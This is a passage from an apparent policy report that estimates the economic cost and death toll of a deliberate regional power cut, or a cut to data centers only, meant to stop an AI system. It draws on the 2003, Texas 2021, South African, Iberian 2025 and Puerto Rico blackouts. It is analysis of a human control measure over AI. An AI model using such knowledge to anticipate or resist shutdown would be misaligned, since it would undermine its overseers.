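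| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,000 | $667,000 | $22,700 | $35,700 |
| 2 hours | $3,300 | $407,000 | $12,800 | $21,300 |
| 4 hours | $2,000 | $253,000 | $8,100 | $13,300 |
| 8 hours | $1,400 | $196,000 | $6,500 | $10,400 |
| 16 hours | $1,100 | $239,000 | $9,500 | $13,600 |

The figures for small businesses are very high because a small shop uses so little electricity that even a moderate loss is large per MWh. The one-hour value for all customers has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Only 1.2 percent of businesses replied, and 36 of those were large, so Brattle added answers from a similar survey in part of Texas. The Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid operator, has a similar one-hour value of $32,503. Texas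 regulators adopted the estimates for their work on market design, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

Europe has no single value of lost load. ACER (2024), the EU's agency for energy regulators, explains that countries weigh this figure against the cost of new power plants to decide how reliable their supply should be. They are supposed to follow a common method but apply it differently. According to *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024), the choice of how to measure what consumers think an uninterrupted supply is worth can change the result fivefold. ACER's *Evaluation of responses* (2026) still describes considerable variation between countries, and the European Commission has told the agency to provide values for all of them.

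### Why the value changes with time

In Texas, the average value falls by about 70 percent between one hour and eight hours. Much of the cost comes at the start, when machines stop in the middle of a job and staff have nothing to do. A longer outage spreads that initial cost over more undelivered energy. If *F* is the initial cost for each MW cut off and *r* is the cost of each MWh after that, the value for an outage of *t* hours is:

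*V*(*t*) = *F*/*t* + *r*

Setting *F* to $28,900 and *r* to $6,800 reproduces the one-hour and eight-hour values and comes close at two hours ($21,300) and four ($14,000). At 16 hours, however, the formula gives $8,600, while the survey figure is $13,600. Costs therefore seem to build up faster at some point after the eighth hour, perhaps because food has spoiled and businesses expect to lose a second working day.

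Nobody knows how far this continues. Brattle also calculated values for outages of one and three days but warned against using them directly to plan for such outages. Few people have been through outages that long, and the indirect effects on communities start to matter more.

Warning customers lowers the cost of a power cut, since they can finish a production run or buy ice first. A government trying to stop an AI system might not want to give the system that much notice.

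The average also depends on who loses power. Big customers connected directly to the transmission network usually keep their power during load shedding in Texas, and leaving them out raises the one-hour value to $61,394. A regional disconnection would cut them off too, so the lower figure, which includes them, is more appropriate.

### The 2003 blackout

The best-known estimates of the cost of the 2003 blackout in North America range from $4 billion to $10 billion. ICF Consulting used the formula above. It divided the outage into seven periods, from 61,800 MW of demand unmet in the first four hours to 1,000 MW on the last day, for a total of about 919,000 MWh not supplied. It then assumed each MWh was worth 80 to 120 times the retail price of $93, which gave a cost of $6.8 billion to $10.3 billion.

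The multiple came partly from a study of New York City's 1977 blackout. That study estimated direct costs, such as spoiled goods and lost wages, at 66 cents per kilowatt-hour and indirect costs at $3.45. Indirect costs, which are the hardest to measure, therefore made up more than four-fifths of the total.

*The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), from ELCON, an association of large electricity users, summarizes several other estimates. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, added up separate losses to get a total of $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion. Its central estimate of $6.4 billion includes $4.2 billion in lost income for workers and investors. Utilities lost another $1 billion to $2 billion, and spoiled or lost goods cost $380 million to $940 million. The Department of Energy estimated the total at about $6 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated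 $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone, as quoted in *the blackout* (2004), a blog post.

These estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the task force may have drawn its range from the earlier estimates and ICF's result depends almost entirely on its multiple.

The evidence is firmer for manufacturers in Ohio. According to a survey by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, about 12,300 of them lost a total of $1.08 billion, an average of nearly $88,000 each. Power was back in most of the state little more than a day after it failed, but plants stayed shut for 36 hours on average because restarting production took extra time.

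Insurers bear only part of a blackout's cost. ICF cites a preliminary estimate of $3 billion for the insurance industry, from a newspaper article headlined "Insurers Say Most Policies Do Not Cover Power Failure."

### Texas in 2021

In *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Golding, Kumar and Mertens calculated the cost of the blackout from undelivered energy alone. Operators shed an average of about 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 MWh in total. The economists valued each MWh at $6,733 for firms, which they calculated by dividing output by electricity use, and at $117.60 for households. The total was $4.3 billion, or about $4,400 per MWh.

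The household value is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the retail price of electricity. For a family that spent three days in a freezing house, it counts only the electricity they would have bought. At ERCOT's 16-hour survey value, the cost of the same undelivered energy would be $13.4 billion.

Golding and colleagues also quote early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion, which are 19 to 30 times their own figure. Donald (2021), in *Winter Storm Uri 2021*, an article for the Texas Comptroller, says this range covers physical damage and lost economic opportunities as well as the loss of power. Estimates of insured losses were only $10 billion to $20 billion.

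The highest figures, $195 billion to $295 billion, come from an economic consultancy, according to CBS News' *Last Week's Winter Storms Could Cost Texans $200B To $300B*. A year later, the Texas section of the American Society of Civil Engineers was still using a figure of up to $300 billion and comparing it with $161 billion for Hurricane Katrina, according to Texas Public Radio.

The Perryman Group's *Preliminary Estimates of Economic Costs of the February 2021 Texas Winter Storm* (2021) puts the loss at $197 billion to $296 billion in "total expenditures," which generally means sales at every stage of production. The firm started with estimates of property damage and used a model of the whole economy to add the effects on other businesses over time. Total expenditures count the price of flour when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread. Gross product avoids this double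 counting, and by that measure the same model gives a loss of $86 billion to $129 billion. The two headline ranges for Texas are therefore much closer than they seem.

| Estimate for Texas | Total | Per undelivered MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Golding and colleagues, from undelivered energy | $4.3 billion | $4,400 |
| The same energy at ERCOT's 16-hour value | $13.4 billion | $13,600 |
| Early estimates of all losses | $80–130 billion | $81,000–132,000 |
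| The Perryman Group, gross product | $86–129 billion | $87,000–130,000 |
| The Perryman Group, total expenditures | $197–296 billion | $200,000–300,000 |

Physical damage explains a little under half of the gap between $4.3 billion and $80 billion. Chuck Watson, a disaster modeler at Enki Research, estimated losses of $80 billion to $90 billion. His estimate includes about $35 billion for physical damage such as water from burst pipes, and insurers would pay for about $20 billion of that (Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021)). It also includes $45 billion for disrupted supply chains and effects on government accounts. Even without the physical damage, Watson's total is about ten times the $4.3 billion estimated from undelivered energy.

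It is hard to say how much of the damage the power cuts caused. Donald reports that 31 percent of Texans had water damage at home. Many of the pipes that burst would probably have survived if the heating had stayed on, but some would have burst anyway. The weather clearly caused other losses, including much of the $608 million that the storm cost farmers and ranchers. Watson thought preventive measures could have avoided about 90 percent of all the losses, which suggests he blamed the failure of the energy system for most of them.

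Energy bills can also confuse estimates of an outage's cost. King and colleagues report that wholesale electricity reached $9,000 per MWh and stayed there, while natural gas rose from well under $10 per million British thermal units to more than $400. Many buyers lost heavily, and some sellers made windfall profits. These payments mostly moved money between companies, so counting the buyers' losses without subtracting the sellers' gains would overstate the cost of the outage.

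### South Africa's disagreement

Load shedding in South Africa cut about 16.6 million MWh of electricity supply in 2023, nearly 17 times as much as the Texas blackouts in 2021. South African economists have years of data, but their estimates of the economic damage differ by a factor of about 20. *Reflections on load-shedding and potential GDP* (Janse van Rensburg and Morema, 2023) compares the South African Reserve Bank's three models with estimates from other institutions, including the banks Investec and Absa and the consultancy PwC. The table shows each estimate of how many percentage points load shedding took off economic growth in 2022.

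| Estimate | Method | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Investec | Value of undelivered energy, reduced for backup power | 0.2–0.4 |
| Reserve Bank, first model | Working time lost in each industry | 0.7 |
| Absa | Statistical link between electricity supply and output | 1.3 |
| Reserve Bank, third model | Statistical link between energy shed and growth | 1.6–2.1 |
| Reserve Bank, second model | Model of the whole economy | 3.2 |
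| PwC | Value of undelivered energy | 3.5–4.2 |

Assumptions about how well firms cope explain part of the difference. Investec first estimated a loss of at least 0.9 points, then reduced it by more than half by assuming that 60 to 80 percent of businesses had backup power. For its lowest estimate, the Reserve Bank assumed that most firms had learned to work through Stages 1 and 2, and it left out power cuts outside an industry's working hours. Its highest estimate includes indirect effects on other firms.

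PwC's estimates are probably too high, even though it halved the energy regulator's cost of R87 to R100 per kilowatt-hour because planned outages cost customers about half as much as unplanned ones. Codera, another consultancy, points out that PwC's later estimate, that load shedding cut growth by up to 5 percentage points, implies that the economy could have grown by nearly 7 percent in 2022 without it. Other methods put the country's potential growth below 2 percent.

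The largest figure comes from CSIR, a state research council. Its *Utility-scale power generation statistics in South Africa 2024* (2025) values each undelivered MWh at R116,570, about $6,400, and reports a cost of R1.25 trillion for 2023 and about R300 billion for 2024. The 2023 total appears to be a mistake, because it matches the sum of CSIR's monthly costs for January to June alone. At the same value per MWh, the full-year cost is about R1.9 trillion, more than a quarter of South Africa's annual output of roughly R7 trillion. According to FTI Consulting's *Out of the Darkness* (2025), the Reserve Bank estimated that power cuts reduced growth in 2023 by 1.5 percentage points. That is about R100 billion.

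A before-and-after comparison gives a much lower value per MWh. The consultancy Nova Economics used the fall in growth during load shedding to estimate a loss of R34.5 billion between 2007 and 2019 (Carlisle, *The Cost of Loadshedding on the South African Economy*). Eskom shed about 3.9 million MWh in that time, so the loss was about R8,800 per MWh, a thirteenth of CSIR's value. A 2008 study for Eskom found a similar value of R9,515 per MWh, but Eskom now considers it outdated (People's Assembly).

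Nova's method can't fully separate the effects of load shedding from those of corruption and weak investment, which were also holding back growth. Another limitation is that spending on generators and solar panels counts toward economic output, although firms buy them only to replace a power supply they used to have.

South Africa's Reserve Bank estimated that outages of about 12 hours a day cost the country no more than R899 million ($51 million) a day (Bloomberg's *Blackouts May Cost South Africa $51 Million a Day, Central Bank Says*). A regional disconnection in a rich country would cost far more. South Africans knew the schedule in advance, had years of practice, and got their power back between cuts.

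### An estimate for the example region

The example region draws 12 GW on average, so a one-day cut leaves 12 × 24 = 288 GWh undelivered. A three-day cut leaves 864 GWh undelivered, and a seven-day cut leaves 2,016 GWh. The table uses the value from Golding and colleagues as the low case and ERCOT's 16-hour value as the high case. The last three rows instead use Texas's total losses per undelivered MWh, and the figure without physical damage comes from Watson's estimate.

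| Basis | Dollars per MWh | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value of lost load | $4,400 | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| High value of lost load | $13,600 | $3.9 billion | $12 billion | $27 billion |
| Texas total without physical damage | $46,000 | $13 billion | $40 billion | $93 billion |
| Texas total, low | $81,000 | $23 billion | $70 billion | $163 billion |
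| Texas total, high | $132,000 | $38 billion | $114 billion | $266 billion |

Applying ERCOT's value for a one-hour outage to every hour of the first day would give about $10 billion, but that would count what a sudden interruption costs customers 24 times.

If the region's people each produce about $85,000 a year, roughly the American average, the region produces about $2.3 billion a day. The low estimate for one day is a little over half of that, which is plausible for lost production alone. The high estimate is more than a full day's output, which is possible because people also lose food, comfort and sleep. The Texas totals are 10 to 16 times daily output. A cut in mild weather could hardly do that much harm in one day, because no pipes would freeze and no ice would block the roads.

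A reasonable estimate for one day in mild weather is therefore $1 billion to $4 billion. A cut in freezing weather could cost several times as much. The seven-day figures are the least reliable because they are calculated as if every day cost the same. The Texas survey suggests that costs build up faster as an outage goes on, but some businesses could reduce their losses by moving work elsewhere or catching up later.

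The estimates also include 48 GWh a day for data centers, many of which would run on their own generators. Leaving that energy out lowers each total by about a sixth.

None of the totals properly accounts for deaths. US government agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million when they assess new rules. At that rate, the 100 to 200 deaths estimated for the first day would add $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion, at least as much as the low estimate for everything else.

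### Cutting off only the data centers

Disconnecting the region's 2 GW of data centers leaves 48 GWh undelivered each day. At ERCOT's 16-hour value for medium and large businesses, that costs about $450 million a day, or $1.4 billion over three days and $3.2 billion over seven. On the high estimate, cutting power to the whole region costs almost nine times as much.

Even $450 million may be too high for the data centers' own losses. Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta imply the equivalent of about 1,200 H100 chips per MW. If each chip earned $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, the site would lose about $2,400 for each MWh of lost power. At that rate, 2 GW of data centers would lose about $120 million a day. If backup power kept the computers running, the owners would lose little more than the cost of the fuel.

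The larger costs would fall on people who use the data centers. A hospital could lose its patient records, a bank its payment system and a shop its website, even if they were hundreds of miles away and still had power. Surveys of electricity customers leave out these costs because firms report only what an outage would cost them directly. The figures also leave out lost or corrupted data, damaged equipment, interrupted training runs and any compensation the government might have to pay.

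These omissions don't change which measure is cheaper. A regional disconnection would cut off the same data centers, so if it stopped the same computers, their users would lose just as much, on top of the harm to 10 million people.

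## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on April 28, 2025, a mild, sunny Monday. About 55 million people lost power, according to Bialek (2026), most of them for around ten hours. Most large blackouts come with a storm, a freeze or a war, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from losing electricity. This one did not, and both countries depend on mobile phones, card payments and electric trains, so it is probably the best recent guide to the first day of a regional disconnection.

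### A collapse caused by high voltage

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on March 20, 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary by the association of European transmission operators, calls the blackout Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

The explanation depends on reactive power. Alternating current carries active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power, as a lightly loaded power line does, raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

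Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the lines carried less power, both of which raised the voltage. Several large conventional plants were supposed to respond to voltage but often didn't do so adequately. Operators also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to switch them by hand. When the trouble started, only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

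Earlier that day, operators in Spain and France had calmed two oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid, by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW in the minute after 12:32 p.m. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost another 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more followed within two seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:30 the grid had collapsed, and about 25,600 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal had lost power. EPRI gives a higher figure for Portugal, 7,700 MW, perhaps because it includes pumps that were filling reservoirs.

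Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. A Spanish government committee found that relays disconnected 2,037 MW of pumped-storage plants and about 1,400 MW of load from customers on the transmission network. Load shedding corrects a falling frequency, but it can make high voltage worse.

Operators who cut off a region in blocks would be deliberately reducing the load on its lines. This could cause a similar cascade if the grid lacked enough equipment to absorb reactive power.

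UKERC, a British energy research center, rejects in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) the explanations many people gave, which were renewable energy and a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning turbines. The panel found in simulations that more inertia wouldn't have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe. It did not assign legal responsibility. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, and the energy regulator has announced penalty proceedings.

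The rest of Europe kept its power. In less than a second, the flow between France and Spain swung from 3,807 MW into Spain to 5,587 MW out of it, and relays then disconnected the lines. Because generation and demand in Spain and Portugal disappeared together, the neighboring grids had to make up only for the power crossing the border, which was about 1,000 MW when the last alternating-current line to France disconnected.

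Shutting down a region's power plants and cutting off its customers together would therefore probably disturb its neighbors less than opening all the feeders at once, though operators would then have to restart a dead grid.

### Restarting two countries

Red Eléctrica had power from France at its first substation ten minutes after the collapse. The table gives the main steps in Spanish time.

| Time | Progress |
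|---|---|
| 12:43 p.m. | French power reaches the Hernani substation in the Basque Country |
| 1:04 p.m. | Moroccan power reaches southern Spain |
| 1:07 p.m. | The first Spanish customers, drawing 31 MW, get power back near the French border |
| 1:35 p.m. | French power reaches Catalonia |
| 2:34 p.m. | The Moroccan connection trips, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 2:46 p.m. | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
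| 3:14 p.m. | The first coal, gas or other thermal unit reconnects |
| 5:49 to 7:53 p.m. | Operators join the main Spanish islands together |
| 6:36 p.m. | A line from Spain brings power to Portugal |
| 10:30 p.m. | About half of Spain's demand has power |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 4:00 a.m. | Every Spanish transmission substation has power |
| 7:00 a.m. | 99.95 percent of Spain's demand has power |
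| 2:36 p.m. | Spain ends the grid's emergency status |

The often-quoted figure of 16 hours for Spain is roughly how long it took to restore the transmission grid. Some customers waited longer because distribution companies still had to reconnect them.

Spain planned to build islands in seven zones, beginning with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Several attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighboring zones. According to Power Magazine, some black start units were hard to start, and solar and wind plants that operators couldn't control made the small islands unstable. Telephones failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

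The panel recommended realistic black start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup for voice communications.

*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis from a German university, reports that France supplied up to 2 GW and Morocco 900 MW, together about 11 percent of the load Spain had lost. Spanish gas plants contributed the most to restoring supply, raising their output from about 5 GW before the blackout to about 12 GW.

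The connections helped the recovery more than their share of the power suggests. They gave Spain a steady frequency to rebuild around, and its three main electrical islands all started from a border. When an island failed, operators could rebuild it from a part of the grid that was already live. The connections also helped restore outside power to Spain's nuclear plants within about two and a quarter hours, compared with an average of seven hours at the American plants affected in 2003. The four Spanish reactors that had been running shut down safely and relied on emergency generators for cooling until then.

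A grid can also begin to recover without a connection to a working neighbor, as Portugal's did for the first six hours. Operators restarted the north from the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant and the south from the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that other starts failed and that operators had to rebuild some islands (separately powered sections of the grid). Portugal still finished restoring power almost four hours before Spain, though its grid is much smaller and it had help from Spain in the evening.

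Spain restored an average of about 1.4 GW an hour. At that rate, restarting the example region's 12 GW would take nearly nine hours, but it could take as long as Spain's restart if the region, being smaller, had fewer places to start from. If a government ordered a one-day cut and let the high-voltage grid go dead, the last customers might be without power for 33 to 42 hours. The one-day estimates of deaths and costs for the region are somewhat low for this kind of cut because they assume everyone gets power back after exactly 24 hours.

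### Trains, phones and fuel

The most detailed account of the blackout's effects outside the power system is *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. According to the report, the blackout disrupted 1,879 train services. Signals and overhead lines lost power, and the trains stopped safely, many of them far from a station. On the high-speed network, 64 long- and medium-distance trains needed help. Sixteen of them were in stations. Evacuating and assisting the other 48 took more than four hours, and the passengers of two trains spent the night on board. Passengers on ordinary lines could usually leave without help because stations were closer together.

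Train service took longer to recover than power. On April 29, crews had to clear stopped trains from the tracks and get drivers to where they were needed. Nearly 100 high-speed services ran more than two hours late. Over the two days, operators canceled about 3,000 publicly subsidized services, affecting 1.4 million people. Most traffic was back to normal by the end of the second day.

A government planning a regional disconnection could prevent much of this by stopping trains at stations first. Even an hour's notice would help. Spain's railway managers first heard from Red Eléctrica at about 1:45 p.m., more than an hour after the collapse, when it told them to expect power to start returning within six hours.

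Beck Peccoz reported that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Card payments failed in shops, and most filling stations could not pump fuel or take payment. The loss of phone service also slowed the restoration of electricity, because operators of different parts of the grid had trouble reaching one another. CNMC supports a draft law requiring backup power for important parts of the phone network, but warns that a target based on the share of the population covered could leave out rural areas. It also recommends digital radio alerts, which work without the internet or a mobile network and can reach battery-powered receivers on standby. A government that cut power to a region would need something similar to tell people what was happening.

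Hospitals managed fairly well. Their generators kept operating rooms and intensive care units running. There were isolated failures and some trouble getting fuel in the first hours, which the emergency services resolved. Power Technology, citing Reuters, reports that hospitals suspended routine work.

Spain's refineries also shut down. The country keeps at least 92 days' worth of oil and fuel in reserve, and the government authorized companies to release three days' worth as a precaution. Spain had no general fuel shortage, but traffic jams and idle loading equipment delayed deliveries.

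The gas network met all demand during the blackout, including demand from the gas plants that did much to restart the grid. Terminals that turn imported liquefied gas back into vapor stopped working, and the last did not restart until about 2 a.m., but demand had fallen and the pipelines already held a reserve. The pipeline from Algeria worked all day. A data center with its own gas plant could probably have kept running, which is further reason to doubt that a short regional power cut would stop such sites.

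Spain's Interior Ministry declared a national emergency and deployed 30,000 police officers, who had several hours of daylight to direct traffic and help stranded passengers. The grid was again meeting about half of Spain's demand little more than an hour after sunset, so the blackout is weak evidence of how public order would hold up during several nights without power.

### Eight deaths, or more than 150

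Konstantinoudis and Riou report eight officially confirmed deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of these deaths resulted from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires as people improvised light, heat or power. Spanish media counted ten deaths in Spain.

Two studies of excess deaths in Spain give much higher totals. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used the country's daily mortality monitoring system. Konstantinoudis and Riou used the best-performing of three models. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent intervals.

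| Period | García-García and colleagues | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | −20 (−80 to 40) | 14 (−59 to 80) |
| That day and the next two | 147 (−35 to 330) | 167 (28 to 300) |
| Full week | Not estimated | 72 (−202 to 319) |

The two studies' three-day totals are close, but both count largely the same deaths, so they don't independently confirm each other. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, but Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over.

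Chance could also explain some of the excess. García-García and colleagues compared the three days with 162 overlapping three-day periods at the same time of year. The blackout period had the twelfth-largest excess, so about one period in fourteen had an excess at least as large. An effect is still plausible because deaths were 7.2 percent above expectations on each of the two days after the blackout, when the consequences of missed care might have appeared. Some deaths on the day itself may also have been recorded late.

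The excess mostly disappears over the full week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have otherwise. After New York's 2003 blackout, by contrast, the risk of death stayed slightly elevated for the rest of the month.

Portugal had an estimated six excess deaths over the three days, with an interval from 65 fewer deaths than expected to 73 more. The Spanish rate would imply roughly 40 excess deaths in Portugal, which is well within that interval, so the estimate doesn't show that Portugal avoided the harm seen in Spain.

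If the roughly 45 million people in mainland Spain were without power for an average of ten hours, the blackout lasted about 19 million person-days. The 167 deaths then amount to about 9 per million people per day, about the same rate as in New York in 2003. At that rate, a one-day cut in the example region would cause around 90 deaths, with a range from about 15 to 160. Using the official count instead would give only four deaths. The Spanish result supports the lower end of the earlier estimate of 100 to 200 deaths on the first day, at least in mild weather.

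The blackout also interrupted Spain's system for monitoring deaths. Civil registries take four days on average to submit a death to the system. They stopped sending reports during the blackout, and the connection stayed down for a few days before the backlog arrived. Officials deciding whether to extend a regional disconnection could also lack current death counts.

### The cost, then and since

If the 31.5 GW of lost load was off for an average of ten hours, Spain and Portugal went without about 315 GWh, slightly more than the example region would lose in a full day. At the values per megawatt-hour used for that region, the blackout would have cost roughly $1.4 billion to $4.3 billion. Those values come from Texas, where incomes are higher but businesses use more electricity per dollar of output.

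Economic output provides a check on this figure. Spain and Portugal together produce roughly €5 billion of output a day, so if the blackout stopped half a day's production, the loss would be about €2.5 billion, which is within the same range. The final loss was probably smaller because some businesses, such as factories, could make up lost production with extra shifts later in the week. Restaurants couldn't recover Monday's missed lunch sales, and food that spoiled in freezers was a permanent loss.

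Recovery also took longer than restoring power. Refineries restarted gradually. At noon on April 29, Spanish solar plants were producing only about half as much power as forecast the day before, according to Linnert and colleagues. The wholesale electricity market stayed suspended that morning.

Spain still operates its grid more cautiously because of the blackout, at extra cost. Red Eléctrica applied stricter security standards from April 30, 2025. Regulators have since limited how fast some plants can change their output and temporarily changed operating procedures. Spanish rules already required gas plants to adjust to the voltage, so one way to keep it steady is to pay them to run even when solar power would be cheaper.

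Suppose that, as a precaution, the operator keeps an extra 2 GW of gas plants running for eight hours a day, and their electricity costs €50 more per MWh than the power it replaces. With these invented figures, the precaution costs €800,000 a day, or about €290 million a year. After several years, the total could match a low estimate of the cost of the blackout itself. Such precautions should become cheaper as solar and wind plants start to control voltage too, a change CNMC wants to speed up.

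A government that deliberately cut power to a region wouldn't necessarily face this continuing cost, since the blackout wouldn't have revealed a new weakness in the grid. But if the restart went badly or the outage spread to neighboring areas, operators might reasonably demand larger safety margins.

### What a longer cut would change

The damage in Spain and Portugal stayed small because the power failed in the middle of the day and was back for nearly everyone before the next working day. The weather was also mild, so few people were in danger from heat or cold.

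A deliberate cut lasting longer than the Iberian blackout would probably have much the same immediate effects. Trains would stop, shops would lose card payments, and phone networks would fail within hours. The blackout is useful evidence about these effects because they had time to develop fully. It is much poorer evidence about water supply, since pressure in many places fails only after a day or so, and about people who depend on regular medicine or dialysis.

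The ten-hour blackout was too short to reveal some problems, and fuel distribution is the clearest example. CNMC concludes that Spain had enough stored fuel for a longer refinery shutdown, but that a longer blackout might have stopped the fuel from reaching customers. Some pumps and depots had no generators, and others could run theirs for only a limited time. Hospitals and data centers might then have run out of diesel even though the country still had almost three months' supply in storage.

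In Spain and Portugal, everyone involved was also trying to restore power from the start. By the afternoon, some areas had electricity, so hospitals there could receive patients and people could charge phones and buy fuel. A disconnected region would have no such areas until the government ended the cut.

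## Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and cut off electricity to the whole island of about 3.3 million people. The last customers waited almost 11 months for power, in the longest blackout in American history. The blackout provides some of the best evidence on what happens when power is out for months. But the storm also wrecked homes, roads and water systems, so the harm from losing electricity is hard to isolate.

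### Eleven months to reconnect everyone

The grid was already in poor condition before Maria, and Hurricane Irma had cut power to 70 percent of customers two weeks earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico*. PREPA, the government-owned utility, couldn't produce regular estimates of how many customers had power again until January 2018. The October figure in the table comes from a Congressional Research Service briefing (2017). The others come from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

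| Date | Time since Maria | Customers with power restored |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2017 | 13 days | 5.4 percent |
| January 3, 2018 | 3½ months | 58 percent |
| February 10, 2018 | Almost 5 months | 75 percent |
| March 20, 2018 | 6 months | 93.4 percent |
| May 18, 2018 | 8 months | 98.9 percent |
| August 15, 2018 | Almost 11 months | 100 percent |

The final 100 percent leaves out buildings too damaged to reconnect safely. PREPA also based its estimates partly on which lines crews had repaired, so they don't show new outages. An accident near a transmission line blacked out the whole island on April 18, 2018, but the estimate for that day stayed at 97 percent.

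The main reason for the delay was physical damage. Maria brought down local lines and also high-voltage lines, which often survive weaker hurricanes. Mainland utilities normally send one another crews by road, but crews for Puerto Rico had to come by sea or air, and at first the ports and airports had no power. The island had few spare parts, and suppliers were running short because hurricanes had just hit Texas and Florida. Some of Puerto Rico's equipment also wasn't standard on the mainland.

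Financial and organizational problems caused further delays. PREPA was about $9 billion in debt and had stopped clearing trees around its lines, which made the damage worse. It didn't formally ask mainland utilities for help until October 31. Ten days after the storm, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of federal repairs, but the Corps had never led a job like this in the United States and had no contract ready. The number of lineworkers rose from about 1,800 in early November to nearly 6,000 in early February, and the share of customers with power then rose from 73 to 86 percent in 11 days.

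Federal agencies provided about $3.9 billion to restore service, according to a separate GAO report. That is about $2,600 for each of PREPA's 1.5 million customers. Some of the repairs were temporary or partial.

### Sixty-four deaths, or thousands

In December 2017 the official death count was 64. A forensic examiner had to confirm each death, either in San Juan or by traveling to the body. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* attributes the low figure mainly to rules that counted only deaths the storm caused directly, such as drownings. Federal guidelines also cover deaths from lost medical care, but few doctors knew how to apply them, and some worried about liability. Death registry staff saw that far more people than usual were dying, but hardly any death certificates mentioned the hurricane.

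Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, avoided death certificates altogether. Their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 and asked who had lived there and who had died. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 18 had died in 2017 before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days from landfall to the end of the year. The annual death rate after the hurricane was therefore:

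38 ÷ (9,504 × 102/365) = 14.3 per 1,000 people

The death rate after the hurricane was 62 percent above the rate for the same months of 2016. Applied to the whole population, the increase comes to 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because each of the 38 deaths recorded in the survey adds about 320 to the total. If the interviewers had happened to record 26 deaths, the estimate would have been about 800. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to report them. A rough correction for this and for household size raises the estimate to 5,740.

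The George Washington University team commissioned by the governor counted every registered death from September 2017 through February 2018. They fitted a model to deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season and how poor each municipality was. The model predicted 13,633 deaths, but 16,608 people died, an excess of 2,975 deaths. The governor adopted that figure on August 28, 2018 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

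Other studies also used death records. Researchers at the University of Maryland found 1,205 excess deaths in September and October. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier. This comparison doesn't adjust for the people who had left the island.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Deaths (95 percent interval) |
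|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | Individual deaths that examiners attributed to the storm | To December 2017 | 64 |
| Kishore and colleagues | Household survey, compared with 2016 | September 20 to December 31 | 4,645 (793–8,498) |
| George Washington University | Registered deaths, compared with a model | September to December | 2,098 (1,872–2,315) |
| George Washington University | The same | September to February | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) |
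| University of Maryland | Death records | September and October | 1,205 |
| *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors* | Registered deaths, compared with a year earlier | September 13 to March 31 | 1,650 |

The two best-known estimates conflict less than they seem to. The university's figure for roughly the same months, 2,098, is well inside the survey's interval. It is also more reliable, because it is based on all registered deaths instead of a sample that included 38 deaths.

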